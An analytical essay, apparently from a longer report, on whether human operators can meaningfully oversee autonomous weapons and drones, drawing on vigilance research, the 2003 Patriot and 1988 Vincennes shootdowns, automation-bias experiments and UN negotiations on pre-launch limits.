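*Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an Army doctrine under which crews could stay with their tanks at the edge of a battle zone for up to 72 hours, with little to do, before facing the sudden, heavy demands of battle. Very little research had examined how well people make this change, but the existing work suggested that it could seriously harm their alertness.

An operator who turns from one drone to another faces a small version of the same problem, and has to recall where the drone is and what it was doing, then work out what has changed. Cummings and Mitchell wanted to measure how long this takes but could not, because mouse movements showed when a person had selected a drone but not when the person had understood its situation. An overseer with 30 seconds to use a veto might spend much of that time working out which village is on the screen.

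Hunt and colleagues studied the related problem of a swarm that suddenly grows or shrinks. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through, and the participants had to report its colour and rate their workload. When the swarm shrank slightly, people tended to report at least as much workload as when it had been the smaller size throughout, as if the earlier effort lingered. When it grew by eight drones at once, their accuracy dropped. Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones gradually. That seems sensible, but their participants only watched clips online and didn't have to direct the drones or decide anything.

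### When each interaction is a decision to attack

The OFFSET robots could "neutralise" enemies, but printed tags stood in for the fighters, civilians and bombs. A robot's camera read each tag and software looked up what it represented, so the commanders never had to judge from a poor image whether a man was carrying a rifle or a rake. Their success is good evidence that one person can send a hundred robots around a town, but little evidence of how many attacks one person can judge.

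For attacks, the formula can give a higher fan-out when operators rush their checks. If an operator approves each target with a three-second click and the neglect time is 60 seconds, the fan-out is 21 drones. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, the fan-out is three. An analyst who only times busy operators may record the clicks and conclude that each operator could take on more drones. The interaction time should come from trials that measure how long people need to tell lawful targets from mistaken ones, including any time they need to look around the target or ask someone else.

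The fan-out is also an average, so it does not show peaks like those Feigh and Pritchett warned about. Suppose each drone over the valley finds a possible launcher once every ten minutes, and each check takes two minutes. The fan-out is then six, so one operator seems to be enough for all six drones. But if three drones find something at once, the operator will not start on the third for four minutes, by which time the launcher may have driven away. Keeping the operator below 70 per cent busy would limit them to four drones, and even then requests could arrive together.

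The formula also treats an interaction as a repair. For example, when a drone drifts off course, the operator corrects it and its performance recovers. Nobody can undo an attack on the wrong vehicle, so the operator has to pay attention before the strike. A commander can save attention by ordering a group of drones to attack any launcher they find, but an army should not describe that as human approval of every attack.

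### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army used its Patriot batteries in the 2003 Iraq war mainly to stop ballistic missiles. The batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, judged them a substantial success as missile defences. Up to 62 American and allied units took part. They engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths.

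Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery guarding an airfield in northern Kuwait hit a British Tornado, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Another battery later shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot. The Patriot system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, Fox News reported, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which then bombed the battery's radar. The pilot believed the radar belonged to the enemy.

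The Defense Science Board found that the batteries' operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. MIT Technology Review reported that the crew at the control station saw the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. This helps explain the disagreement over whether the crew that shot down the Tornado had an approval role or only a veto. Even if a person had to approve the launch, that person saw mainly the result of detection, tracking and classification that the computers had already done.

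The crew that shot down the Tornado had about 60 seconds to decide whether it was a returning bomber or an Iraqi missile, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). A ship's crew can have less time than that. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder, which should have identified the aircraft as friendly. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report noted that the command's investigators found the crew had fired in what they took to be self-defence and had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement.

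The Defense Science Board identified three weaknesses. The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries received too little information from other radars and sometimes had weak links to their own headquarters, so a crew could be "very much alone". The automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but this war had nine missile engagements and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, more than 4,000 for each missile.

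With so many friendly flights, even a small error rate can make a large share of missile warnings false. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one flight in 10,000, it would give about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. An operator who had learnt in training that the software was almost always right would have no reason to expect this. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British.

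The case is related to complacency, but the Army had taught its operators to rely on the machine, whereas the operator in the Uber crash broke the rules by looking away. The Defense Science Board wanted crews to have more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to match. The board based this advice on expert judgment, not a trial, and admitted that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. In a heavy missile attack, though, a crew with more control might let a missile through if it stopped to question each warning, and the board expected future wars to bring missiles and hostile aircraft at the same time.

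### What helps, and how much

Shorter watches have the best support. Mackworth found that people detected more signals when they worked for shorter periods, took breaks and heard how well they were doing. The sentry study also supports shorter watches. After the Tempe crash, Uber limited its operators to four hours per shift in the driver's seat. This limit may reduce fatigue, but four hours is far longer than the half hour in which most of the vigilance decrement appears.

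Giving a watcher something to do is less reliable. In some experiments a little extra mental work prevented the decline, but Loeb and colleagues found that more than a little brought it back. Unrelated jobs may also compete for the watcher's attention, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under that kind of competition. Managing a schedule didn't help the people in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment to watch their drones. The activity should probably be part of the judgement itself. For example, an operator could mark any people and vehicles in the image before the software shows its label.

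Training can also help people stay attentive. People who first practised with frequent signals later detected more signals when they became rare. Patriot crews might have benefited from exercises in which the software was often wrong. Planting false targets in a live system is riskier, because an operator might dismiss a real mistake as a test or approve a real attack thinking it was a test. In one experiment, the smell of peppermint improved detection but did not make the work feel less demanding.

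Uber also returned to two operators per car and installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problem, but it had no figures showing how many lapses they prevented. A camera can detect where someone is looking, but not whether they are thinking about what they see. A second person can take over part of the work and notice when a colleague has stopped paying attention, but adds less protection if both rely on the same icon.

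Reducing the number of systems per person follows directly from the fan-out formula, and it shows how many people good attention requires. If one operator can properly oversee four of the valley drones, six drones need two operators on watch. If operators alternate half an hour of work with half an hour of rest, the army needs four people per shift, or twelve to cover a day in three shifts. An army that cannot spare twelve people could fly fewer drones or fly them for fewer hours.

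## What the operator must know to act

A rested operator with one drone to watch and a minute to decide can still approve the wrong attack because a single fact is missing. A colleague may know that fact, or it may be on the screen in a form that nobody can use in time. Analysts can find such gaps by starting from the decision and working back to the information it requires. If they start from what the sensors can deliver, the screen may show the data that is easiest to send instead of what the operator needs.

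### Working back from the decision

The operator needs any information that could change what they ought to do. When deciding whether a vehicle may be attacked now, for example, they need to know whether people are standing beside it. They need to know the vehicle's colour only if colour distinguishes the enemy's launchers from their own.

MIL-STD-46855A gives analysts a checklist of 23 items for critical tasks. The important ones for a decision to attack are the information the operator requires (including the cue to begin), the information available, the possible decisions, the time available, feedback, the chance of recovering from an error, and competing tasks. The standard lists required and available information separately, so a designer cannot assume that the screen shows what the operator needs.

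Suppose one of the six drones over the valley finds a vehicle at three in the morning and sends a request to attack it. The table compares what the operator needs to know with what an imaginary but plausible screen shows.

| Item | What the operator needs | What the screen provides |
|---|---|---|
| Cue to begin | Which drone sent the request, and how urgent it is | A chime and the drone's number |
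| Target | Features that separate a launcher from a lorry or tractor | A still infrared image and "launcher, 90 per cent" |
| Surroundings | People and buildings within reach of the blast | A narrow view that leaves out a house 40 metres away |
| Military value | What destroying this launcher would achieve tonight | Nothing, though the commander's staff know |
| Machine's condition | Whether the camera works, and whether the software can recognise vehicles like this one | A green light for the radio link |
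| Possible decisions | Attack, refuse, wait, look again or ask someone | Two buttons, "approve" and "reject" |
| Time available | Seconds until the launcher may fire or leave | Seconds since the request arrived |
| Doing nothing | Whether the drone will then wait, leave or attack | Nothing |
| Feedback | Whether the drone received the answer, and what the missile hit | "Order sent" |
| Chance of recovery | The last moment to steer the missile away | Nothing |
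| Competing tasks | Which other requests are waiting, and which is most urgent | A list in order of arrival |

Some of these gaps have simple remedies, such as a "look again" button or a telephone line to the commander's staff. Showing the operator the house is harder. If the camera zooms out far enough to include it, the vehicle may become too small to identify, so the operator needs two looks, and the second takes up some of the available time. An analyst should count information as available only if the operator can find and understand it before the deadline, which excludes a warning on page 200 of a manual.

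The Department of Defense also has analysts examine degraded modes of operation. With a poor radio link, the operator's image might be ten seconds old, which hardly matters for a parked launcher but a great deal if a bus is approaching.

### Three levels of situation awareness

An operator can have information on a screen without understanding what is going on. Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, explains these levels for diplomats.

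At the first level, the operator in the valley sees a vehicle and three people. At the second, the operator understands whether the people are farmers loading hay or a crew reloading a launcher. The third level matters because the missile lands after the operator decides to fire. If the missile takes 20 seconds to arrive, a bus travelling at 15 metres a second will move 300 metres in that time, so a road that is empty at the time of the decision may not be empty at impact.

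The remedy depends on the level at which the operator fails. A sharper camera helps an operator who cannot see the three people, but not one who sees them clearly and has never learnt what a crew reloading a launcher looks like. An operator who understands the scene but forgets the bus might need a line on the map showing where it will be in 20 seconds.

Operators need this awareness of the weapon as well as of the target and its surroundings. Puscas argues that an autonomous weapon and its controls should let people observe the weapon's status, predict its behaviour and direct it. A green light shows only part of that status. The operator also has to know the weapon's limits, for instance that the software has never been tested on vehicles under camouflage nets. Puscas reports that cars with partial automation are especially prone to crash when the driver believes the car is doing more than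 it is. Software that flags unfamiliar cases would help, provided that its designers can make it recognise them. If the software keeps learning after the operator has been trained, the operator's knowledge of its limits goes out of date.

Operators easily overlook what happens if they do nothing, because on most days they answer in time. An operator who has moved from a system that attacks only with approval to one that attacks unless vetoed may think that leaving a request unanswered is cautious, when it now lets the attack go ahead. The checklist in MIL-STD-46855A includes feedback on a failure to act. On a weapon with a veto, this feedback could be a countdown beside the words "will attack unless stopped".

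### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The Airbus climbed towards the ship along a regular route to Dubai. About seven minutes after take-off, Vincennes fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

A Navy investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. But sailors in the ship's control room reported that it was descending and speeding up, and one reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigators thought this sailor's equipment might still have been pointing at Bandar Abbas and picked up a military aircraft on the ground there.

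The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had placed F-14s at Bandar Abbas, and the ship was already in a gunfight. The crew repeatedly warned the aircraft by radio and got no answer. Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The investigators suspected that stress and a fixed idea of what was happening had led sailors to distort the data without realising it.

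Later writers draw opposite lessons. Puscas blames a complicated display and too much trust in Aegis. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, blame too little trust, arguing that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. Neither account quite fits. The crew would have done better to believe the altitude on their own consoles, so "too much trust" is an odd description. But "rejected" suggests that someone saw the right answer and overruled it, when Aegis supplied a height and a code and people had to work out what the aircraft was. In Endsley's terms, the elements were present but the crew failed to understand them.

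The display probably made this harder. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US military officer, reviewed the investigation and noted that the large screens did not show altitude, so officers had to look back and forth between displays. A single altitude figure also can't show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, so someone had to remember an earlier figure and compare the two during a gunfight. The decision required that information, and an arrow beside the aircraft's symbol would have provided it.

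### The Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

In the Vincennes case the ship had the right data. The F-15 pilots who shot down the two Black Hawks did not know that a controller on the radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters into the no-fly zone. A different controller was talking to the fighters.

The helicopter crews had stayed on the first controller's radio frequency after entering the zone, so they could not hear the fighters. They flew among mountains, where radar contact was intermittent, and their label disappeared from the controllers' screens shortly before the lead F-15 pilot reported a contact. The second controller answered that nothing was showing there. The pilots queried the helicopters electronically and got no lasting friendly reply, in part because the helicopters were sending the wrong code for that area, which nobody had told their crews to change.

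The F-15 pilots then flew past at high speed to look. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks, which made their outline more like an Iraqi Hind's. The pilots also believed that no friendly aircraft would be in the zone before them, because the helicopters were not on their schedule for the day. About eight minutes passed between the first radar contact and the shootdown, and a radio call to ask the first controller would have taken seconds.

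An analyst who studied only the F-15 cockpit might see that the pilots needed a better view but miss that they also needed to know whether any friendly helicopters were in the zone. The pilots were told only that a radar screen was empty. That can mean "we have checked, and no friendly aircraft are there" or merely "our radar detects nothing". These are very different grounds for a decision to fire, and a well-designed screen or radio procedure would distinguish them.

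Endsley holds that each team member needs awareness for their own responsibilities and a shared picture where their goals overlap with those of other members. The controllers' goals overlapped where the helicopters were. Under MIL-STD-46855A, analysts list the communications a task requires and how the people involved interact. Analysts doing that here would have had to ask who tells the fighters about helicopters, and by what radio.

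### Why a fuller screen can make the decision worse

An operator has only a few seconds to take in everything on a screen, so adding information, the obvious response to both accidents, leaves less time for each item. Admiral Crowe thought that a captain needed some way to separate crucial data from the rest, which means that part of the remedy for Vincennes was to show the captain less information.

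Puscas describes studies of reconnaissance drones in which operators wanted to "fly the camera", pointing it where the mission required and leaving the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw to software. The designers therefore removed direct control of the aircraft's movements. An information-needs analysis would have led to the same design, because an operator looking for people near a launcher does not need to know the angle of the wings.

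US policy requires controls that are "readily understandable to trained operators", but Puscas warns that designers may take this as a call for simple screens. Many engineers who study complex systems think that a simple screen only hides the complexity. In 2003, Patriot crews saw simple icons that were wrong. Operators need to be able to get quickly from an icon to the evidence behind it.

Automatic cues that mark possible targets may not help an operator much. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment in which people searched for underwater threats with and without such cues. The cues did not improve performance at times of day when people were alert. With the cues, detection held up as people grew tired, but tired people became more confident in their false alarms. An operator who feels sure at the end of a night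 shift may therefore be a poor judge of when to ask for a second opinion.

A filtered screen can also leave out the right answer. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a targeting screen on which software highlights one building while aircraft run low on fuel. Because the software has determined which options the commander sees, the commander can examine that building thoroughly and still never learn of a better target or a reason to wait. To guard against this, an analyst could have the screen show how many candidates the software discarded and let the operator look at them.

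### What an explanation supplies

When an operator can't check a system's conclusion, designers often propose that the system should explain it. Researchers distinguish transparency, which shows people what a system is doing as it does it, from explainability, which accounts for an output afterwards. Puscas considers transparency more useful during an operation, and explanations more useful for reviewing attacks and learning how the system behaves.

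One common technique, LIME, changes parts of the input slightly and records how the output changes. Suppose that software labels a vehicle "launcher, 90 per cent", and that the score falls to 40 per cent when LIME blanks out the long tubes on its back. The operator learns that the software relied on the tubes and so knows where to look, but LIME does not show whether they are launch tubes or drainpipes. LIME is also sometimes unreliable.

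A percentage explains even less. Puscas gives the example of an 87 per cent probability that something is a legitimate target, and asks what the other 13 per cent means. There is a further problem. Suppose that the software recognises 87 per cent of launchers and wrongly labels 13 per cent of other vehicles as launchers. In trials where half the vehicles were launchers, a vehicle with that label really was a launcher 87 per cent of the time. In a valley where only one vehicle in 20 is a launcher, the figure is:

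(0.05 × 0.87) ÷ (0.05 × 0.87 + 0.95 × 0.13) ≈ 0.26

The software might display 87 per cent even if three out of four vehicles with the label were something else. The operator needs to know what traffic the developers tested the software on, but few screens have room to show this.

Experiments give mixed evidence that explanations help people use AI advice well. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and whether offenders would reoffend, with advice from an AI model. Adding an analysis written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in tutoring, wrong AI suggestions led people to wrong decisions whether the suggestions came as a label alone, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. Tutors made this mistake less often than members of the public, but with labels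 alone they still decided wrongly in 66 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong.

Other results are better. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* cites earlier experiments by the same team, in which people used automated advice more accurately, by about 0.43 standard deviations, when they saw more of the information behind it. Puscas also cites studies in which information about a system's uncertainty improved people's performance, including when they had to take over from it. The better and worse results are compatible if people benefit from material they can check for themselves. A fluent paragraph supporting the machine's answer gives the operator another reason to agree, and it may be just as fluent when the answer is wrong.

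### Accepting and rejecting the machine's advice

Automation bias can lead a person to follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

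In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants in two simulations decided whether people were enemies or civilian allies, then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's random opinions made participants about 20 per cent less accurate. Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. This is somewhat reassuring for the safety of civilians, but a robot could still persuade a soldier that a real attacker is a civilian.

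Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as well tested.

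After receiving advice from an AI, people who knew least about AI changed their answers 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That is plausible, but changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so these rates measure willingness to take advice more directly than bias. People also changed their answers more often when the images were harder.

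Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were of similar age and had been to university. On the easier images, where people could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those with right advice, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

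Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and knowledge of AI may explain the difference. The cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds they were right 77 per cent of the time, while the civilians were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The statistical adjustment may not remove all of that advantage, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice.

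They also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, which would make aversion far more common than bias, but the trial counts cast doubt on this. The 236 cadets each saw five easier images, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 trials with easier images would have included AI advice. The researchers analysed 516, so they seem to have included nearly all of these trials and counted cadets as rejecting the advice even when they were already right and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

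Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested a close replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that these personnel approved a strike more readily if intelligence officers had supplied the information than if the AI system had, especially when they expected high collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study. Their abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), adds that explanations led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. But greater willingness to approve strikes is good only if the targets are right, and comparing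 approval rates does not establish that.

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, found neither bias nor aversion. They had 81 Australian officer cadets play a gunner protecting soldiers 500 metres away. Each cadet watched 12 short films in which a stranger produced a weapon or a harmless object, and had to choose whether to shoot. The films had correct, wrong or no AI-style labels on the screen, which made no significant difference to the cadets' choices. In one set of films the harmless object was an oddly shaped camera. For clear pictures with wrong labels, the researchers' model estimated that cadets chose correctly 94 per cent of the time if the stranger held a rifle but only 32 per cent if the stranger held the camera, and correct labels did not significantly help.

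The researchers blurred the films for a second round in case participants had found the first too easy to need the labels. They again found no effect, but only 27 cadets took part in that round, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre, apparently about the same project, rightly calls it too hasty to conclude that such systems do not affect battlefield decisions.

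Together, the experiments do not support the claim that people always defer to machines. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a review in which too little reliance was more common than too much. It contrasts judges who ignored helpful advice on bail with doctors who changed correct diagnoses to match an AI system's wrong ones. People seem to resist wrong advice better when they can see the answer for themselves, as the cadets could with the easier aircraft. They seem to resist it less well when the evidence is ambiguous, as it is in a mammogram and probably in an infrared image of a vehicle under trees.

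The aircraft experiments may also understate the danger, because the advice in them was wrong about half the time and an army is unlikely to buy a system that unreliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. This finding fits the research on complacency. It also means that an operator's record with an unreliable prototype is a poor guide to how the same operator will behave once engineers have improved the system.

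### Sharkey's argument about quick reasoning

*Staying in the Loop*, a 2016 book chapter by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, gives a psychological reason to distrust an approval role. Sharkey, who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, relies on the distinction between automatic reasoning, which is quick and effortless, and deliberative reasoning, which is slow and needs attention and memory. Automatic reasoning works well for routine tasks, but it tends to suppress doubt, invent causes and intentions, favour what a person already believes, and ignore missing evidence.

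These faults are serious in someone who has to approve an attack. The operator in the valley sees the word "launcher", assumes the three people are its crew and does not think about the house outside the picture. The crew of the Vincennes mistook a climbing airliner for an attacking fighter, although their data showed it climbing. Sharkey concludes that a person should deliberate about the target before any attack begins. Choosing from a list of targets might be acceptable if the person has time to deliberate about each. Approving a single target that a program has selected is unacceptable because the easiest response is to agree, and having only a brief chance to veto is worse.

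One reply is that quick judgements can be very good. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, jointly concluded that people can trust it when the situation has regular patterns and the expert has had the chance to learn them from feedback. Someone who has sorted thousands of aircraft with immediate correction may meet both conditions. An operator who approves strikes on vehicles often does not, because they may never learn who was inside. The reply therefore supports quick judgement in some weapon roles but strengthens Sharkey's case in others.

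The experiments also count against Sharkey's assumption that people will tend to agree with a program. The cadets seldom followed wrong advice, even after seeing an aircraft for only seven or ten seconds, and the Israeli personnel trusted the machine less than they trusted people. But these results do not show that the participants deliberated. A person can reject a machine's advice as automatically as accept it. Someone who rejected it by reflex would let real launchers escape, and would protect no one when the reflex failed.

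Cummings accepts much of Sharkey's premise but concludes that the slow thinking should happen earlier, when officials approve targets and engineers certify weapons. She writes in Technology and Society that putting operators under time pressure, with too much information and lives at stake, is "very far from meaningful human control". Sharkey also wants people to think before an attack begins, but about the particular target and its circumstances at the time. Planners can do most of that thinking days ahead if the target is a bridge. They can also judge the military value of the launcher in the valley in advance, but they cannot know whether someone will have just walked out of the house when the attack begins.

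## Limits set before launch, and whether they are enough

If nobody can judge each target while a weapon is searching for targets, people may still control it by deciding beforehand what it may attack, where and for how long. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the UN expert group asked governments whether the law always requires human judgement and control while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise them earlier.

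The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) sets out the main limits. It would have states limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. It would also have them ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and that it can be switched off in time or will disable itself.

### What each limit tells the person who activates the weapon

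Suppose an officer sends a drone into a valley between two and four in the morning to destroy up to two rocket launchers, and the drone can attack without further human approval. The limits on place, time, type of target and number of targets each make it easier for the officer to foresee what the drone will do.

Because the drone may attack only launchers, the officer can ask a lawyer in advance whether such targets are lawful. "Vehicles carrying soldiers" would be a much worse category. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while, then carries civilians again before the strike. A launcher is safer because it remains a military object whoever is near it. But it will look the same to the camera if, since the drone took off, its crew has surrendered or the officer's own side has captured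 it.

With a limit on area, the officer knows which map to study and which houses to ask about. The limit fails if shepherds or refugees come into the valley after the officer has looked. Jamming can also give the drone a false position, so that it searches the next valley, which nobody has checked.

A time limit matters because the officer's information goes out of date. If groups of civilians enter the valley at random, on average once every τ hours, the chance that at least one group arrives during a mission of t hours is:

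chance of an arrival = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

If one group arrives every ten hours on average, the chance of an arrival during the mission is about 5 per cent for a half-hour mission, 18 per cent for two hours and 63 per cent for ten hours. The officer can therefore reduce the risk a great deal by launching later and keeping the mission short. But the formula holds only if arrivals are independent of the fighting, and in a war they often aren't. Shelling in the next village could put everyone on the road within minutes, and then even a half-hour mission would be too long.

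The limit on engagements caps the damage if the software is worse than expected. Suppose ten civilian vehicles an hour pass through at night and the software mistakes one in 200 for a launcher. In two hours the drone meets 20 vehicles and makes 0.1 mistaken attacks on average. On a twelve-hour daytime mission with 60 vehicles an hour, it would meet 720 and make 3.6 mistaken attacks on average, if it had enough missiles. A cap of two attacks limits the mistaken ones to two, but it does not make either attack more likely to be right, so the drone could fire both missiles at tractors before it finds a launcher.

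A ban on self-modification keeps the test results relevant. If the software retrains itself on what it sees during the mission, the officer no longer knows whether it mistakes one vehicle in 200 or one in 20. Even when the software is fixed, a change in enemy behavior can make the results out of date. If launcher crews start hiding their vehicles under hay, the one-in-200 figure no longer applies. The December draft also prohibits only "significant" changes, so somebody has to decide which changes are significant.

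Deactivation differs from the other limits because it lets people use what they learn after launch. If the officer hears at 2.40 that refugees are on the road, a recall order can save them, as long as the radio link works and the missile is not already on its way. Under the draft, however, states could instead choose a weapon that destroys or disables itself, and a timer set for four o'clock would not protect the refugees at 2.40.

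Timers also fail. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons allows up to 10 per cent of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. It therefore requires a second mechanism that deactivates the mines, so that at most one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

A weapon can be programmed before launch to break off its attack if people gather near a launcher. Such an instruction helps when someone foresaw the change and a sensor can detect it, but it does not help when a ceasefire is declared.

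To judge whether limits like these are enough, an analyst can compare how long the officer's information is likely to stay true with how long the weapon is allowed to act on it. A torpedo aimed at a warship in an empty stretch of ocean will probably arrive before anything relevant changes. If a drone searches the edge of a village for two hours, the officer's information may be out of date after the first ten minutes.

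### The case for deciding earlier

Cummings wants officials to approve targets and engineers to certify weapons before launch, because people have more time to decide then. Cummings calls this meaningful human certification and thinks it should replace meaningful human control as the goal.

Certifying that a weapon rarely makes mistakes takes many trials. If it makes none in n independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence, showing that the rate is below 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials without a mistake, and showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. The result holds only for conditions like those in the trials, so someone has to turn the certificate into limits on use, such as "open country, no snow", and the commander has to know whether conditions meet them.

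In 2025 the philosopher Nathan Wood argued that people can exercise control through the parameters they set for a weapon's use. Commanders already control artillery in a similar way. They choose the place, the time, the type of shell and how many to fire, although the crew can't control where each fragment goes. But a shell lands near the chosen point whatever is there, whereas an autonomous drone's point of impact depends on what its sensors detect.

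Research for NATO has similarly looked for human involvement across a system's whole life, from its design onwards. The GGE on LAWS adopted much of this approach in December 2025. Under its draft, states would review a weapon's legality while studying or acquiring it, and again after any modification that significantly affects how it identifies, selects or engages targets. They would also test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators and commanders, and reduce automation bias.

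These measures can supply what the officer needs at launch. A delegate told the experts on 2 September 2026 that realistic simulations help inform the judgement required for lawful use, according to a United Nations transcript. The delegate thought that what matters is whether a system is predictable and explainable enough to inform that judgement. This standard is sensible because an officer deciding whether to launch needs to know how often the drone mistakes tractors for launchers, but may not need to know how its software works.

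Life-cycle control can also become an empty phrase, because every weapon has designers, testers and reviewers. To be useful, it has to specify what each of them decides and must tell the next person. Even if they do their jobs well, they can't know who will be standing beside the launcher. Sari's reading of the duty to verify targets is also a serious difficulty for limits set before launch. If the duty concerns the particular object in front of the weapon, an officer who approves a category of objects has not yet fulfilled it.

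### The case for judgement over each use of force

Campaigners object that limits set before launch leave the most important decision open. As Anews explains, the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely what, when or where it will strike. The campaign group Article 36 would require a person to take a positive action to start each attack.

Early control might satisfy Article 36 if the drone's whole two-hour search counts as one attack, because the officer's order to launch is then a positive action that starts the attack. It can't if each missile is a separate attack. A government could avoid the rule by defining "the attack" to cover a month of operations across a province, so a rule of this kind needs its own limits on time and area.

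Stop Killer Robots (2025) asked the experts for prohibitions and positive obligations that would "reject the automation of killing" and keep meaningful human control in the use of force. It later joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (2026) in calling for a protocol that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others. The campaigners would therefore accept some weapons that find their own targets. They disagree with the supporters of early control mainly about weapons that target people, and about how much a person must know when activating the rest.

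The ICRC would accept limits set before launch for attacks on missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, but would ban weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. It finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. They could attack people the law protects, including civilians and fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. A weapon that keeps killing soldiers after they try to surrender may also violate the ban on denying quarter (leaving no survivors).

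This argument depends partly on performance, so a machine that reliably recognised surrender would weaken it, but the ICRC's other reasons would remain. It expects that police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort. It also fears that armed groups and criminals would obtain them. Better recognition software would make these groups more dangerous if they wanted to kill a particular kind of person.

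The proposed ban would still allow a weapon to kill people in or near its target. If the drone destroys a launcher while three soldiers are reloading it, the soldiers die even though the drone's target profile describes a vehicle. Distinguishing between vehicles and people as targets makes sense as a way to reduce mistakes, since a launcher is easier to recognise than a combatant. The distinction is harder to justify if the objection is to machines killing people at all.

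### Dignity and accountability

Suppose trials show that a weapon mistakes civilians for fighters half as often as trained soldiers do. That would be a good answer to people who oppose autonomous weapons because of their mistakes, but not to people who think that using one wrongs even the fighters it identifies correctly.

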